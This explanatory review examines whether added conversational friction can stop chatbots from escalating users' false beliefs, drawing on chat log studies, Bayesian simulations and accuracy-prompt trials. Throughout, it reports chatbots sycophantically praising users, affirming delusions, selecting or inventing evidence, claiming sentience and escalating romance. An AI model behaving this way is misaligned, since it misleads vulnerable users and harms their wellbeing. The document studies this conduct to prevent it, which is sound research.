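# Can deliberate conversational friction stop chatbots from escalating users' false beliefs?

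## What conversational friction is and the problem it is meant to solve

Conversational friction is time, effort, questioning or interruption deliberately added to an otherwise smooth exchange with a chatbot. Examples include a pause before the reply and a question where the user expected praise. Software designers usually try to remove such friction. The case for putting some of it back rests on reports of people who talked to chatbots such as ChatGPT for weeks and became convinced of things that were not true.

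Newspapers often use "AI psychosis" for cases in which chatbots escalate users' false beliefs, but many of these users have no diagnosis, and narrower terms are more useful. Belief escalation means that a user becomes more confident in a false claim, or the claim becomes broader, during a conversation. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user and model build up a false belief together. The term describes the conversation and is not a diagnosis. Friction has a longer record on social platforms, where companies have asked people to consider a post's accuracy, or made them wait, before sharing it. Unlike a feed of posts, a chatbot replies to the user, and its replies are part of the problem.

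### Nineteen chat logs

The most detailed evidence on such spirals comes from a team centred on Stanford University. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. According to the study's preprint, which lists its authors in a different order (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the team found some participants through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally. Allan Brooks, whose own spiral was widely reported, helped with introductions. Only four participants gave their age and sex. Where the team could identify the model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

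Several of the conversations began with career advice, a screenplay or ideas for inventions. Nine of the 19 logs eventually included new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of the chatbot as conscious. Four users thought they had supernatural powers, and three thought someone was watching them. After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, one user believed they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

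In Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, first author Jared Moore describes how these spirals usually unfold. A person puts forward a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model encourages it and helps elaborate it, without the pushback a friend or therapist would give. The model's behavior is called sycophancy, a tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not they merit it. Training helps explain this tendency, because developers tune models partly on people's ratings of replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that such ratings can reward agreement and flattery over accuracy. In feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, they found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than the average conversation.

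A model also reads the earlier text of the conversation, called its context, before each reply. Praise in one reply is therefore part of the input to the next, which is why statistical models of escalation follow both sides turn by turn. (A turn is one message by the user or the model, and an exchange is one of each.)

Moore and colleagues' latest figure is that more than 70% of chatbot messages in the 19 logs were sycophantic. The introduction to their preprint gives "more than 80%", but a chart in the same preprint agrees with the lower figure. The team used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score each message from 0 to 10 against written descriptions of 28 behaviours, with the three preceding messages as context. They counted a chatbot message as sycophantic if it scored high enough on at least one of the sycophantic behaviours, and averaged the rates over users so that the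 heaviest user, with 121,415 messages, did not dominate the average.

The 70% covers behaviours of very different seriousness. Chatbots explicitly praised, encouraged or reassured the user in 65% of their messages, claimed that the user or the idea had grand significance in 37.5%, and summarised what the user had just written in 36.3%. They dismissed counterevidence in only 2.7%. When Moore and colleagues checked samples of these labels by hand, most raters confirmed 15 of the 18 messages that Gemini had marked as praise or encouragement, but only 4 of the 13 it had marked as ascribing grand significance. Those samples are tiny, but they suggest that the 37.5% is too high.

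The study also has no comparison group. A chatbot helping with a cover letter also tells people they are on the right track, and the logs can't show how much more often chatbots praise users in a delusional spiral. The study excluded logs without signs of delusion, so it can't show how often heavy praise doesn't lead to delusion.

Some chatbot behaviours went with longer conversations. For each behaviour the team fitted the equation

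log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (behaviour present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

and took the exponential of β₁ as the ratio between the messages left after a message with the behaviour and after one without it, at the same relative point in the conversation. For romantic interest, from either side, the ratio was above two. Conversations also ran longer where the chatbot claimed to be sentience-bearing, overstated its abilities or ascribed grand significance to the user. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest, and after such a message the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages.

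At any given fraction of a conversation, the number of messages left is proportional to the total length, so the equation in effect compares long conversations with short ones. It therefore can't be used to tell whether flirtation prolongs conversations or tends to occur in ones that would have been long anyway.

### How common severe cases are

Nineteen volunteers who say that chatbots harmed them cannot show how many others there are. Estimates exist, but they count different things.

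OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users around that time, so this is more than half a million people a week. However, the figure counts people with possible symptoms, whether or not a chatbot contributed to them, and people with psychosis use chatbots for the same reasons as everybody else. OpenAI also warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones.

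Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. A conversation fell into this class if the model confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. They consider this a lower bound because people seldom return to a chat to report what they did next. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, well ahead of invented facts.

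Hospital records give a smaller number. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center identified 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%. Of the 28, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, and in 64% the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. It rarely set off new ones. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes a search of patients' notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", so the study missed anyone whose clinician never asked about chatbots or never recorded the answer. Still, the low count fits what some clinicians have seen. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of such patients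 after reading the news, but he reports in Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came.

Some cases do not fit the pattern of prior illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. A single case cannot settle whether the chatbot started the mania or the mania drove the chatbot use. Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal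 the secrets of AI psychosis*.

Severe cases are rare, at least as a share of conversations, so a delay or challenge that applies to every conversation will fall almost entirely on people who are in no danger. Either it must inconvenience them very little, or the system must identify the few conversations that need it.

### What counts as friction

The fullest attempt to define friction for dialogue had nothing to do with delusions. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, define positive frictions as "intentional movements that slow down the course of an interaction" for the sake of a long-term benefit. The user may find them unwelcome and the task may not strictly need them, but they can encourage slower, more reflective thinking about uncertain assumptions. The authors distinguish five types:

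- Assumption reveal, in which a speaker states a belief that had been implicit ("I assume you mean the center of town").
- Reflective pause, such as "let me think", or a halt when the plan changes.
- Reinforcement, in which a speaker repeats an earlier statement of their own for emphasis.
- Overspecification, which adds detail that nobody asked for.
- Probing, which puts a question to the other party.

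İnan and colleagues tried three of these (assumption reveal, overspecification and probing) on two kinds of task. Both used a simulated user, a language model that plays the human's part. On travel and restaurant bookings, success rose from 56.4% without friction to 62.8% with all three types together. On household chores in a text-based simulation, clarifying questions raised success from 51.5% to 59.0%, but all three types together lowered it to 46.1%. İnan and colleagues suspect that the talk used up the limited number of steps. They also warn that too much friction can frustrate people and drive them away.

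This is evidence that a well-placed question helps a system identify what a person wants. A delusional spiral is a different problem, because the chatbot has already identified what the person wants to hear. Two of the five types of friction, reinforcement and overspecification, might even do harm there, because they repeat and elaborate what is already in the conversation. In the 19 logs, repetition and elaboration were a large part of how the false beliefs grew.

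Sorting friction by what the designer changes is more useful for belief escalation. Suppose a user writes, forty turns into a conversation, "My formula fits three of the last four big earthquakes. You said it was groundbreaking. Should I warn people?"

*Slowing* delays the reply. Latency is the time between sending a message and seeing the first word of the reply. The app might increase it by a minute, but the reply could still call the formula groundbreaking.

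*Rewording* changes the user's message or the model's reply so that the model affirms less. The software might turn the message into a neutral question before the model reads it, asking whether a formula that fits three earthquakes out of four has any predictive value. A developer could also leave the message unchanged and instruct the model to ask how many times the formula predicted an earthquake that never happened.

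*Redirecting* changes the direction of the conversation. The system might stop developing the formula and offer to help the user present it to a seismologist before anyone sends out a warning.

The kinds of friction overlap in practice. A hard question takes time to answer, so rewording often also slows the user down. A study that combines them cannot show which one caused any effect.

### The model's words, the user's words and the user's belief

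Studies of friction also differ in what they measure. The model's words are the easiest to study, since researchers can run test conversations and score the replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), for example, audits 56 conversations of 20 turns each to compare how far different chatbots encourage or resist conspiratorial and disordered thinking. Simulated users make such tests cheap and spare real people the risk. But a simulated user has no beliefs to change, and when it appears to grow more convinced, a language model is only generating what a person in that state might write.

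The user's words come from real logs. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages, after many rounds of work to separate sincere statements from role-play. Role-play can turn into sincere belief within one log. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

Researchers have to ask users what they believe. In an experiment, they can have people rate their confidence in a claim before and after a conversation. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Interviews provide the person's own account, but it depends on their memory and how they now see the episode.

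These measures can diverge, particularly when a chatbot uses friction. A user who finds the chatbot slow or argumentative may stop mentioning the earthquake formula to it. Both the user's and the chatbot's messages in the log will then look healthier, but the user may be as sure of the formula as ever and may have taken it to a different chatbot.

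## How a false belief grows from one turn to the next

Most accounts of delusional spirals describe a feedback loop in which the user's confidence and the chatbot's affirmation strengthen each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this bidirectional belief amplification and compare it to folie à deux, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. They argue that both sides contribute, because chatbots are sycophantic and people prefer information that fits what they already believe.

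To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, a second play the chatbot, and a third rate every message for paranoia. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid user message predicted a more paranoid reply (coefficient 0.450), and a more paranoid reply predicted a more paranoid user message (0.374). However, the researchers had told the simulated users how paranoid to be and had given the chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. They also accept that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking.

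*AI Psychosis* (2026) also reports that delusion-related language can grow over long conversations with AI. It grew most in interpretations of events, such as those involving threats or the user's own importance, and less in descriptions of experiences.

### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which a loop like this can form without a gullible user. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

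The user is unsure about some fact H. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 that they are dangerous. H = 1 is true throughout, but the user starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, H\*, drawn at random from their current belief. If they are 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, they state that view 70% of the time.
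2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, D₁ and D₂. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. Formally, p(D = 1 | H = 1) = 3/5 and p(D = 1 | H = 0) = 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, and reports one of the two at random, truthfully. With probability π it is sycophantic, and chooses whichever report ρ maximises p(H = H\* | ρ), the user's resulting confidence in the opinion they have just stated. It may invent that report.
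4. The user updates by Bayes' rule: p_new(H) ∝ p(ρ | H) × p_old(H).

The term p(ρ | H) depends on what the user thinks of the bot. A user who has never heard of sycophancy takes every report as honest. Each report in favour of the false view therefore multiplies the user's odds on that view by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and each report against it divides the odds by 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user's confidence in the false view, p(H = 0), rises over time. They call it catastrophic if that confidence reaches 99% at any point within 100 rounds. Starting from even odds, this takes twelve more reports for the false view than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130 and 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1. The bot only validates whatever the user said last, with no aim of persuading anyone of either view.

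The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot, but significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all users ended up in one. A bot that always flatters gives users no information about the world, so they are equally likely to become certain of the true view or the false one. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for π in leading models, based on measurements published in 2025.

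They also tried a bot that invents reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every π above zero. Random errors don't compound in the same way, because the user's growing confidence doesn't affect which error comes next.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar result for a chatbot that offers examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis. The user mistakes these for independent evidence. If d₀ is what the user knew beforehand and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then averaged over many users

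E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

As a group, the users learn nothing, but each becomes more confident in the hypothesis they started with. Batista and Griffiths also tested this prediction on 557 people.

### Why true statements and warnings help only partly

Chandra and colleagues next restricted the bot to true reports, though it could still choose which of the two pieces of evidence to mention. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with π, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1.

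The probabilities in step 2 explain both results. Both pieces of evidence point to the truth 36% of the time, both point away from it 16% of the time, and they disagree 48% of the time. The bot has a choice only when they disagree. A user who says that vaccines are dangerous will therefore hear support from a truthful but fully sycophantic bot in 64% of rounds. A bot free to invent evidence would support them every time, and an impartial one only 40% of the time. A user who says that vaccines are safe hears support from the truthful sycophantic bot in 84% of rounds. The true view gets more support, so fewer users spiral. But 64% is still more than half, so someone who keeps voicing the false view will on average drift further towards it.

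The other remedy was a warning. Warned users know how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but not how often the bot is sycophantic (π), so they have to estimate π and H together. If the replies keep matching their opinions, they infer a high π and give the replies less weight. The warning greatly reduced spiralling. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, notes that the vertical axis for warned users stops at 0.015, compared with 0.6 for unwarned users, so at most about 1.5% of warned users spiralled at any level of π.

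Even so, the rate stayed significantly above that of an impartial bot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. A bot that only sometimes flatters also gives some informative replies, so the user has good reason to keep listening but cannot tell which replies are flattery. From π = 0.6 upwards the rate fell, because constant flattery is easy to detect. Those users avoided delusion by ignoring the bot, which left them close to the 50% they started with.

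Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. When the user had been warned, the truthful bot did more harm than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces of sycophancy than made-up claims do. Two real users, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, also kept spiralling after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic.

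Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well people could resist being misled. That is true only within the model, where the bot is the user's sole source of information. A real person can ask a friend, look something up or lose interest. Most people also start well below 50% confidence that they have overturned physics, and Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals in every condition. The simulations show that sycophancy can mislead someone who reasons perfectly, but their percentages don't predict how often real users will spiral.

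Later models add some of what this one leaves out. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which satisfied users make the chatbot more sycophantic, which speeds up the spiral. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, let the belief relax by itself. If L is the log-odds of the delusional view, and the user has no initial leaning either way, their equation simplifies to

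dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh L.

Here a is the strength of the chatbot's echo multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, and r is the rate at which the user would switch between the two views without the chatbot. Near L = 0, sinh L is almost equal to L, so a small leaning dies away if a is below 2r. Above that threshold, it grows until the user is nearly certain of one view or the other, though strong enough outside evidence can still pull them back. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit the equation to any data, so the threshold for real users is unknown. But the equation implies that a modest cut in sycophancy could matter a lot near the threshold and very little far above it.

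### Four pathways in real conversations

Simulations can show that a loop is possible. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for one in practice by fitting a statistical model to 390,447 messages in the logs of 19 users, which Moore and colleagues had described. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. It flagged 28.6% of the chatbots' messages, nearly twice the share it flagged among the users' messages.

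The statistical model predicts the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion, with one equation for each speaker (H for the human, C for the chatbot):

log-odds(user message) = α_H + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH

log-odds(chatbot message) = α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC

The α terms are baselines. Each z is a running total of earlier delusional messages along one pathway, so that CH, for example, means influence from chatbot to human. Before each new message by the speaker on the receiving end, the total changes as follows:

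z_new = e^(−λ) × (z_old + u)

For influence between the speakers, u is the number of delusional messages the sender has sent since the receiver's last message. For self-influence, u is 1 if the speaker's last message was delusional and 0 otherwise. β is the strength of a pathway, and λ determines how fast the influence fades. The half-life of the influence is ln 2 ÷ λ, measured in the receiver's messages.

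| Pathway | Strength (β, in log-odds) | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 chatbot messages |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 user messages |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 | 2.54 chatbot messages |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 user messages |

A delusional message from the user has a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect is mostly gone within a message or two. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker but lasts longer, and by the second message it is the larger of the two. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasts longest. Added up over time, the effects of a single delusional chatbot message contribute about 4.0 log-odds to the chatbot's own later messages and about 0.9 to the user's.

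These effects accumulate when delusional messages come close together. On average across the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself added 1.08 to the log-odds of a delusional chatbot message, nearly tripling the odds. The chatbot's influence on the user averaged 0.38, and the user's influence on themselves averaged 0.39. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to cause sudden increases in delusional content, which chatbots then sustain.

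A version of the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway fitted the data much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 3,007.66 with three degrees of freedom). This version represents the theory that chatbots merely echo delusions that users would have had anyway.

Some of the estimates are uncertain. The user-to-chatbot pathway appears to be the strongest influence, but its estimate is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval for its average strength of −3.16 to 8.31. With only 19 participants, one or two unusual people can change such an average a lot. The language model's labels also contain errors. About a third of the user messages it flagged were false alarms when judged against the majority of three human raters. The labels describe what people wrote, so the half-lives apply to delusional talk, and the beliefs themselves may last much longer.

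### Why order in time does not prove cause

Mehta and colleagues rely on Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes a second if adding the first's past to the second's own past improves forecasts of the second. Real causes usually produce this pattern, but other things can too.

Suppose a user has hardly slept for three nights and is becoming manic. Their messages hint at a special mission. The chatbot elaborates on the hints and states the delusion outright, and the user states it in their next message. The chatbot's message predicted the user's, but the user might have stated the delusion anyway because of the mania, and the logs don't record the lost sleep.

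The labelling could similarly exaggerate every pathway. The language model labelled each message using the previous three as context, so a delusional exchange may have made it more likely to flag an ambiguous message that came next.

An experiment would separate these possibilities, but as Mehta and colleagues point out, inducing long delusional episodes in people would be unethical. They also modelled only messages that endorse delusions, so their estimates don't cover what happens after a chatbot disagrees, which designers of friction would most like to know.

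Researchers can experiment on chatbots, and these experiments provide stronger evidence for self-influence. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions of each conversation differed only in the model's earlier "Yes" or "No", so nothing else could have caused the change. The earlier answer shifted later ones in all 22 open-weight models Armstrong tested. However, the experiment used one-word survey answers, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a forty-turn conversation about a secret mission.

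Studies of longer tasks also suggest that a model's earlier errors lead to later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces at least 70% of errors in multi-turn tasks to the model's own previous responses. These tasks have right answers and no user whose beliefs might change, so the results support only the chatbot-to-itself pathway. The chatbot-to-user pathway matters most for belief escalation, but the logs alone cannot establish it as a cause.

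### Where friction could act: a worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that their earthquake formula works. Every time the chatbot affirms the formula, the user's odds are multiplied by 1.3:

odds after n affirming replies = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 1.3ⁿ

One reply raises the user's confidence in the false belief from 10% to under 13%, a change they might not notice. The ninth raises it past 50%. After twenty replies, the odds are about 21 to 1, or roughly 95%.

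A constant multiplier is a simplification. A user may give the same praise less weight the twentieth time they hear it, or more if they have come to trust the chatbot. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the unwarned user's multiplier is 1.5 only because of the probabilities the researchers chose.

Slowing the conversation helps only if it changes something else, because the formula has no term for time. Twenty affirming replies bring the user's confidence in the false belief to about 95% whether they arrive a second apart or a day apart. If the waiting makes the user give up after fifteen replies, their confidence ends at about 85%. If the user spends the time thinking, and each reply then multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 1.3, twenty replies bring their confidence to about 81%.

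A delay could also help if belief fades while the user waits. Ghosh and colleagues assume this in their equation but don't show it. Mehta and colleagues can't confirm it with their results, because they measured decay by the number of messages rather than by minutes.

Rewording an affirming reply to make it neutral changes its multiplier to 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. If ten of the twenty replies are neutral and ten are affirming, the user ends at about 60% confidence, well below 95%, after a conversation of the same length. That is still six times the confidence the user started with. To bring the belief back down, some replies would have to give the user reasons for doubt, with a multiplier below 1.

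In the example, whether a reply is affirming or neutral doesn't depend on earlier replies. But in a real conversation, praise in one reply makes praise in the next more likely, so a neutral reply early on may prevent several affirming ones later. Rewriting the user's latest message as a neutral question weakens the user's influence on the chatbot, but the chatbot's earlier praise stays in the context and can still shape the reply.

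Redirecting the conversation stops a false belief from growing but does not reverse it. If the system changes the subject after five affirming replies, the user's confidence in the formula stays at about 29%. After ten replies it stays at 60%, and after fifteen at 85%. Bringing a user from 85% back to 10% would take fifteen equally persuasive replies against the formula, or one much stronger piece of outside evidence, such as a seismologist's list of the earthquakes the formula missed.

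Starting a new conversation can clear the chatbot's earlier praise from the context, but the user still remembers the old conversation and may start the new one already 85% sure that the formula works. Mehta and colleagues' model, however, resets all influence to zero whenever a new conversation begins.

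## Accuracy prompts on social platforms

A delay gives a chatbot user time to think about whether a claim is true, but it doesn't make them do so. On social media, researchers have tried to trigger that thinking directly with accuracy prompts, which are short messages that turn a person's attention to whether content is true without saying which content is false. Psychologists have tested them on tens of thousands of survey participants, and Meta, which owns Facebook, has tested them on 33 million of its users. Most of these studies measured what people shared or said they would share, and only a few measured what people believed.

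### Why people share headlines they would call false

The case for accuracy prompts starts from a gap between which headlines people judge accurate and which they would share. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines from social media, half of them true and half false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group was only 5.9 points more likely to consider sharing true headlines than false ones, but 19.3 points more likely to consider sharing headlines that suited their politics than those that didn't. For example, only 15.7% of Republicans thought a false headline about the arrest of over 500 "migrant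 caravaners" with suicide vests was accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

People might share false news because they believe it, or because they care more about something else, such as helping their party. Pennycook and colleagues favour a third explanation, inattention. They propose that people care about accuracy and can often recognise a false headline, but a fast-moving feed with instant likes distracts them from thinking about accuracy. When asked how important it is to share only accurate content, participants most often answered "extremely important". That fits the inattention explanation, but participants may have overstated how much they care about accuracy.

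Pennycook and colleagues formalise the idea as a model of limited attention. In simplified form, it says

value of sharing = m₁ × a × (how true the post seems) + m₂ × p × (how well it suits my politics) + …

The weights a and p show how much the reader cares about each quality. Each m is 1 if the reader is thinking about that quality and 0 if not. Suppose a is 3 and p is 2 (both numbers are invented), and a post seems false (−1) but suits the reader's politics (+1). A reader who thinks only about politics gets a value of 2 and shares the post. A prompt that brings accuracy to mind lowers the value to −1, and the reader does not share it. But if the post seems true (+1), the prompt raises the value from 2 to 5. In this model a prompt never changes how true a post seems, so it cannot stop people from sharing falsehoods they believe.

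To estimate how much each explanation matters, Pennycook and colleagues ran a study with another 710 people. Some rated each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it, while a control group only decided whether to share. The researchers attributed 51.2% of the control group's willingness to share false headlines to inattention, because willingness was that much lower among people who rated accuracy first. They attributed another 33.1% to people believing the headlines and 15.8% to people being willing to share headlines they rated false. The inattention figure may be too high, because people may be embarrassed to say they would share a headline they just rated false.

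### The standard experiment

In the usual test, the control group sees a couple of dozen headlines, half of them false, and says how likely they would be to share each one. The treatment group does the same, but first rates the accuracy of a single headline that has nothing to do with party politics. The researchers present this as a pretest for some other study. They then rescale everyone's answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

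sharing discernment = average willingness to share true headlines − average willingness to share false headlines.

The effect of the prompt is the treatment group's discernment minus the control group's. Researchers measure discernment rather than false sharing alone because a prompt that made people share less of everything would reduce false sharing without making anyone more careful about truth.

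The same research group later pooled all 20 of the relevant experiments it had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The averages were:

| | True headlines | False headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

According to the pooled estimates, prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group, had no significant effect on willingness to share true ones, and raised discernment by 72%. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share false headlines fell by only about 0.03, and discernment rose by only about 0.04. The percentage increase in discernment is large because discernment started close to zero. The claim in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020) that one prompt "nearly tripled" discernment also reflects a low starting point.

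The group included every relevant experiment and analysed them all in the same way, so unpublished failures do not bias its average. It also found that prompts had the most effect on the headlines people found least plausible, as the inattention account predicts. Combining several prompts seemed to work about twice as well as rating a single headline.

In a control condition relevant to friction, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate how funny a headline was instead of how accurate. This interruption took a similar amount of effort but did not change what they later shared. Participants became more discerning only when the question was about accuracy.

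### A message to 5,379 Twitter users

Survey participants know they are in a study, and they don't actually share anything. Pennycook and colleagues therefore sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers consider highly untrustworthy. Each message asked how accurate the user thought one non-political headline was. The researchers randomised the date of each message so they could compare users who had just received one with users who had not yet received one.

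They scored each link that users shared over the next 24 hours by how much fact-checkers trusted the site, from 0.02 for Infowars to 0.93 for the *New York Times*. The message raised the average score, which had been 0.34, by 4.8% on days when users would have tweeted, or by 2.1% if days without tweets are included. Discernment, the gap between the number of links to mainstream sites and the number to fake or hyperpartisan ones, was 2.8 times as high as before.

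Site scores are a rough guide to truth, since an untrustworthy site can publish a true story. Only 0.9% of the links these users had been sharing led to fake news sites, while 45.7% led to hyperpartisan ones, so the experiment mostly shows people moving towards more reputable outlets. The improvement was also limited to retweets without comment, and the message made no significant difference when users wrote their own post or added a comment. Pennycook and colleagues had expected this, because writing takes more attention than pressing a button.

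### Advertising trials on Facebook and Twitter

A platform would be more likely to show prompts to everyone than to send personal messages. The preprint *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials that showed prompts as advertisements.

Meta's researchers ran the first experiment on 33,043,471 American Facebook users in early 2023. Over three weeks, accuracy prompts replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary ads in each treated user's feed. Some were images with tips for thinking critically before sharing, and others were nine-second videos that encouraged people to check for accuracy. In the hour after the first prompt, the share of users who posted any misinformation was 1.8% lower than in the control group. Among people who had shared misinformation during the previous week, it was 2.6% lower. The prompts had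 no significant effect on the other 93.5% of the sample.

These percentages are relative. Few people share misinformation in any given hour, so even among recent sharers the prompt stopped fewer than one person in a thousand. The trial found no significant effect over the full three weeks. Lin and colleagues conclude that one or a few prompts a week are too few for a lasting reduction.

The Twitter trial used far more prompts. An academic team showed users an average of 2.91 ads a day for between 8 and 22 days, and rotated 50 videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. The trial's three experiments included 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or conspiratorial content. The treatment group shared 3.7% less of this content than the control group. About 40% of the treatment group never saw an ad, and Lin and colleagues estimate a reduction of 6.3% for those who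 did.

The total of 75,763 excludes a fourth Twitter experiment, whose 81,290 users had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently. The ads had no significant effect on them. When Lin and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the reduction was 0.8% and not statistically significant. They argue that prompts can only help people who would otherwise have shared misinformation, which is reasonable and matches the Facebook result. But the trial also found no significant change in the fraction of users' tweets that were low-quality. In one of the three successful experiments, the main outcome was the number of hashtags from a Canadian anti-vaccination protest, which show support for a cause more than belief in a particular falsehood. Counting links to low-quality sites instead gave similar results.

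Another pair of Twitter trials shows how easily field results of this size can mislead. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 users with either a control video or one that taught them to recognise emotional manipulation. They found no meaningful change in sharing, probably because only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw the video. Yet they could produce significant effects in opposite directions by changing the statistical method or by looking at one hour instead of six or 24. Although their video was not an accuracy prompt, the same caution applies to small effects that appear in one time window but not another, such as those on Facebook.

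### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

The best-known challenge to the survey results is *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021). The independent Cambridge team repeated the 2020 COVID-19 experiment with a few updated headlines from the original researchers. With 701 participants, they found no effect (p = 0.67). The rules of the replication programme then required a second round, which brought the total to 1,583. In the combined data, the prompt did raise discernment (p = 0.017, uncorrected for testing twice), but only to 1.4 times the control group's level, compared with 2.8 times in the original study.

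Roozenbeek and colleagues suggested that people may have become better at spotting COVID-19 falsehoods as the pandemic went on, which would leave less for a prompt to improve. They also suspected that the original survey panel contained many inattentive people. In their own data, the prompt had no significant effect on participants who passed all three attention checks. But when the original team analyzed 20 experiments, they found larger effects among attentive participants.

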